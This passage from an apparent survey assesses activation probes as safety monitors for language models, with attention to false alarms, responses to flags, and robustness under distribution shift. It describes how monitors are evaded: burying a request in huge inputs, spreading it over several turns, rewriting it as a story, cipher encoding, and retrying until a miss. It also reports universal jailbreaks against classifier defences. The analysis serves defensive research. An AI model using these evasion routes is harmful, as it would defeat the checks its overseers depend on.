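| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |

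If half the BeaverTails examples were harmful, these figures would imply a false positive rate of about 15%. At that rate, if 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 1,900 would be correct. The WildJailbreak result is much better, but it covers only plain requests, not the jailbreaks that the paper presents as the main threat.

The paper also states that probes can end a harmful response partway through. Its experiments do not test this, because the probe takes one reading at the last token of a complete input.

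### What to do after a flag

Besides stopping with a refusal, Li and colleagues mention writing the answer again or switching to another model, and Schirmer and colleagues mention a stronger checker or human review. None of these helps when the monitor misses a harmful response, because only a flag triggers them. But a milder reaction makes false alarms less disruptive, so the developer can lower the threshold and miss fewer harmful responses.

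| Reaction | If the flag is false | If the flag comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | The user loses a harmless answer | The user keeps what has already appeared |
| Second classifier | The answer usually continues | More text gets out during the second check, unless the system holds it back |
| Regeneration | The user usually gets another good answer after a wait | The system has to withdraw text |
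| Safer continuation | The answer changes, sometimes for the worse | The harmful part stays in the answer |
| Human review | A reviewer's time is wasted, and the user may have to wait | The reviewer is too slow to limit exposure |

A fixed refusal tolerates false alarms worst. Even the fine-tuned version of SafeProbing refused 11 to 18 safe XSTest questions, depending on the model.

A probe can raise many false alarms if a second classifier checks the responses it flags. If the probe catches 99% of harmful responses with a 5% false alarm rate, and the classifier confirms 97% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, together they catch 96% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The classifier has to be accurate on the difficult cases that the probe flags. Cunningham and colleagues' system refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached its second stage. *Building Production-Ready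 Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds, in which a language model judges only the cases that score between them. This saves computation, but false alarms above the upper threshold are not checked.

Regenerating a stopped response makes occasional false alarms less of a problem, because a second attempt will probably pass. It does not help when a harmless question triggers the monitor every time, and it gives a jailbroken model more chances to get past the monitor. If every attempt is harmful and the monitor misses each one with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that a harmful answer gets through in one attempt and up to five retries is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

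The medical version of SingProbe produces a safer continuation by steering away from tokens that a copy trained on medical errors favours. It rescores each likely next token:

new score = (1 + α) × original score − α × error-trained score

Suppose α = 2 and the original model gives one token a score of 5 and another a score of 4, while the error-trained copy gives them 6 and 3. The new scores are 3 and 6, so the second token becomes more likely than the first.

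Steering limited to 64 tokens repaired 11.7% of erroneous answers, nearly as many as the 12.6% for full steering, but it spoiled 2.5% of safe answers instead of 1.8%. Even full steering would increase the number of safe answers only if more than about 13% of the original answers contained errors, ignoring those first judged uncertain. False alarms are therefore more harmful with steering than they might seem. Steering also leaves most errors in place, so it would be a poor choice where a single harmful answer could be disastrous.

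Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they cannot keep up with a response as it appears. In the example with 1 harmful response in 10,000 and a 0.1% false alarm rate, a million responses would produce about 1,095 flags, which would take 55 hours to check at three minutes each. If reviewers check flagged responses afterwards, false alarms do not cut off harmless answers, but any harmful text has already reached users. To find harmful responses that the monitor missed, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged ones. Because harmful responses are so rare in this example, they would have to read about 200,000 to find one.

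## Where do probes fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A probe learns from one set of texts and one version of a model, and both usually change once the probe is in use. A difference between the training data and the real inputs is called a *distribution shift*. After such changes, probes have missed almost every attack placed inside a very long input, separated harmful from harmless requests barely better than chance in Amharic, and flagged 15 times as many harmless requests as before. A developer can fix some of these failures with little effort by changing how the probe combines its scores or by moving its threshold. But no threshold will work if the scores no longer separate harmful text from harmless text.

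### Long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on several kinds of unfamiliar input. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes used hidden states from the user's input, not the model's answer. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests added known jailbreaks, prompts padded with whole code repositories, and harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

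The paper's simplest probe averages a linear score over all the tokens, so it can miss harmful content that makes up a tiny share of the input. Suppose each token of a 200-token harmful request scores 5, each token of the surrounding code scores −2, and the probe flags any average above 0. With 200 tokens of code, the average is 1.5, so the probe flags the prompt. With 899,800 tokens of code, the average is −1.998, almost the same as for code alone, so the probe doesn't flag it. Inputs of this length are realistic for Gemini, and the harmless ones in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

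An *attention probe* replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

score = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is a weight that the probe computes from that token's hidden state. The weighting has limited benefit, because even if the probe gave every harmful token in the example 100 times the weight of a code token, the harmful request would have only 2% of the total weight.

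Taking the highest score instead of an average prevents this dilution. Kramár and colleagues' *MultiMax* probe computes several scores for each token, finds the highest value of each score across the input, and adds these values. But the longer the input, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by accident. As a compromise, they prefer a probe that computes the weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result.

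The table shows error rates in percent. The running-average probe uses the same kind of linear score as the plain average but takes the highest value its running average reaches.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
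| Linear, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Highest 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

Training on long inputs also solves the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The 10-token window does nearly as well without any long training examples. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but the plain average lost it.

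### Conversations with several turns

The multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and become openly malicious over several turns. Here too, the harmless beginning lowers a plain average. Even the preferred probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The training data included conversations of this type but not the long inputs, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain these misses.

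The running-average probe missed only 5.4%, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it had mostly learned to detect the subject. The false alarm rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 of them. If so, the difference between 3.3% and 11.5% is five conversations. A language model generated the dialogues, and real attackers may spread a request over many more turns or change the subject in between.

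### Combining a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues ranked the detectors by combining nine error rates into one weighted figure, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. This combined error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.64% for the preferred probe and 6.18% for the plain average. The researchers write that a variant of the preferred probe outperforms all the language models, but its error of 2.50% is higher than Flash's and Pro's.

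The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. The stated weights are 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. The published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. With the stated weights, the totals would be about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the probe variant and 4.1% for Pro, so the probe variant would rank between Flash and Pro.

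A probe can be useful alongside the language model without outperforming it. In the two-threshold system described earlier, sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a combined system could beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The cost saving is well established, but the accuracy gain is less certain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and Kramár and colleagues identified the best operating points from the test results.

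### New topics and datasets

Wang and colleagues' probes missed most harmful requests from new datasets, but a probe trained on more varied examples can do much better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. This category is broader than harmful content. They had GPT-4o write the training examples in many tones, lengths and styles, and removed those that a word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words.

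McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke a chatbot. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

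The probe may also transfer less well in practice than these results suggest. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. The researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, so the probe was never tested on borderline cases.

Single words caused some of its errors. For example, it flagged a question about leaving through an "emergency" exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same question without that word. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts.

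A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can improve it a great deal. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved with 32 such examples, and with more they overtook the best prompted language model. The fine-tuned language models did not get the same extra examples, so the experiment does not show that probes adapt better than fine-tuned models. The improvement is still a good reason for developers to collect some examples from the new setting before relying on a probe trained elsewhere.

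### Other languages

Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages that are rare in their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusal rates in three models and 23 languages. The rate averaged 87.9% in ten widely used languages and 43.9% in six rare ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer.

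They then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten widely used languages and applied it to the others. It still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, but harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower. A threshold set on English would therefore miss many of them, even though the direction ranked requests well. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each class often improved the results. Adding the direction to the hidden states also restored many refusals, which is evidence that the models use this signal in the rare languages too.

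In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that the harmless requests in such tests are too easy to tell apart from harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them to machine translations into nine languages. The easy test compared harmful requests from AdvBench with everyday instructions, and the hard one used XSTest, where the harmless questions contain alarming words. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B.

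| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model showed the same pattern. Poor translation does not seem to explain all of the drop, because Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored similarly on a translation quality check, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

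The design makes it hard to tell why the probe's scores differ between languages. The test prompts were translations of the English prompts used to train the probe. With only 450 prompts, a probe can fit each one individually and then label a translation correctly if the translation's hidden state is close enough to the original's, which may partly explain the high scores in Spanish. The low scores in Amharic may mean that the model represents Amharic text poorly in general, rather than that it specifically fails to recognise harm.

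Aziz and colleagues agree with Balani and Panda that a threshold set on English is unsafe in other languages, but the two groups disagree about whether resetting it is enough. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports that harmfulness is linearly decodable in all but the rarest languages, which supports a position between theirs. Both groups took their readings at the end of the request, so their figures do not apply to a monitor that scores an answer written in Swahili.

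### Disguised content

Chua and colleagues found only a weak harm signal when an attack disguised the request as code. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the preferred probe missed more attacks when less of the original wording survived. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the plain average and 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many known jailbreaks add text to a request but leave the request readable, so a probe can still detect it within a short window. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as stories, the preferred probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

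Probes may have an advantage when the text is encoded. Kramár and colleagues cite a finding by Youstra and colleagues (2025) that probes defend against ciphers better than language-model classifiers do. A model has to decode a request before it can answer, so its hidden states may contain the meaning even when a classifier that reads the text cannot decode the request.

Checking the answer can also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that when an attacker scattered a harmful request across a longer text, the attack often became detectable once the model began to respond. The answer may also be disguised and look harmless without the request, so they replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that takes both as input. A probe on the answer's hidden states already has some of this advantage, because those states also depend on the request.

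Disguises also reduce the accuracy of the answers an attacker gets. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### A new version of the model

A probe's weights apply to particular positions in a model's hidden states. If further training changes what those positions encode, the probe no longer measures harm, even when the new model represents harm just as clearly. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that call for a refusal, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of model update.

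*Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning followed by quantisation in 54%. Probes on answers may degrade more than probes on requests. In a small check of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 on answers and 0.030 on requests.

Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had mostly survived. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and updated models, fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. This met Duan's standard in all 111 cases that needed repair, although recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough to pass.

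A more common problem, which AUROC can miss, is a shift in scores that makes a fixed threshold flag more harmless requests. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every score, for harmful and harmless requests alike, by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9% of harmless requests. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of requests hasn't changed.

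Updating a model can make a probe's fixed threshold unreliable even when AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the probe and its threshold fixed while replacing one public model with another. When the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. When version 0.2 of the chat model replaced version 0.1, the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by 0.004.

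Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. Most of the increases came from replacing a base model with its chat version. Six of nine updates to chat models or steps in their training kept the rate within a factor of two. The two groups also differed in data and input format, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference in rates.

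Safety training can make a safety probe less reliable. After a short fine-tune on safety data, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after an equally short fine-tune on general instructions. The effect is stronger when a developer trains the model against the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that the model's hidden states then shifted across a fixed probe's boundary. Continually retrained probes had to rotate by as much as 90 degrees to keep tracking these changes.

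Resetting the threshold is a simple remedy. Shire and Kim did this in nine comparisons by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model, which brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Mapping the hidden states back, as Duan proposed, preserved AUROC but often left the false positive rate off target. One version of the map missed the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13 of them. The developer also needs labelled harmful examples to check how many the probe still catches.

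Tsatsos found that probes trained on base models kept their accuracy on distilled successors, although the representation had rotated. Tsatsos judged accuracy by how well the probes ranked requests, but Shire and Kim point out that, at their default threshold, the transferred probes flagged more harmless but alarming requests.

A developer could also avoid the problem by running the text through a separate model that never changes and probing that model instead. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested this for malicious instructions planted in an agent's input. A probe on Qwen3 8B detected these instructions in other models' transcripts about as well as those models' own probes did. Nobody has shown that this result holds for jailbroken answers, and running a second model gives up much of the saving in computation that makes probes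 attractive.

### What a claim of robustness should include

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who optimise against a probe have defeated monitors of this kind. Good results on a fixed set of attacks therefore don't show that a monitor is robust.

A developer who makes that claim should state what access the attackers had. Someone using a chat website may learn only whether an answer stopped, while someone with the model's weights can study the hidden states, retrain the model or run it without the monitor. Results from attackers who had only the website therefore don't show whether the monitor would work against attackers who have the weights. The developer should also name the model version, since an update can greatly change the error rates.

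Testing should be adaptive, so that attackers can revise their attacks after each failure. Kramár and colleagues call their rewritten stories "adaptive red teaming", but in the final dataset Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each request once, without revising it after feedback. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues report much of what a reader needs to judge such a test, including the hours spent, the number of queries, what counted as a successful attack, and the refusal rate on ordinary conversations. The refusal rate matters because without it, a monitor that blocks nearly everything would look robust.

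Their work also shows why a developer should use more than one group of testers. No participant in Anthropic's paid programme found an attack that made the system with a small and a larger classifier answer all eight test questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The system contained no probe, but a developer relying on one group of testers could overestimate a probe's robustness in the same way. At least some testers should be independent of the developer, choose their own methods and be free to publish what they find.
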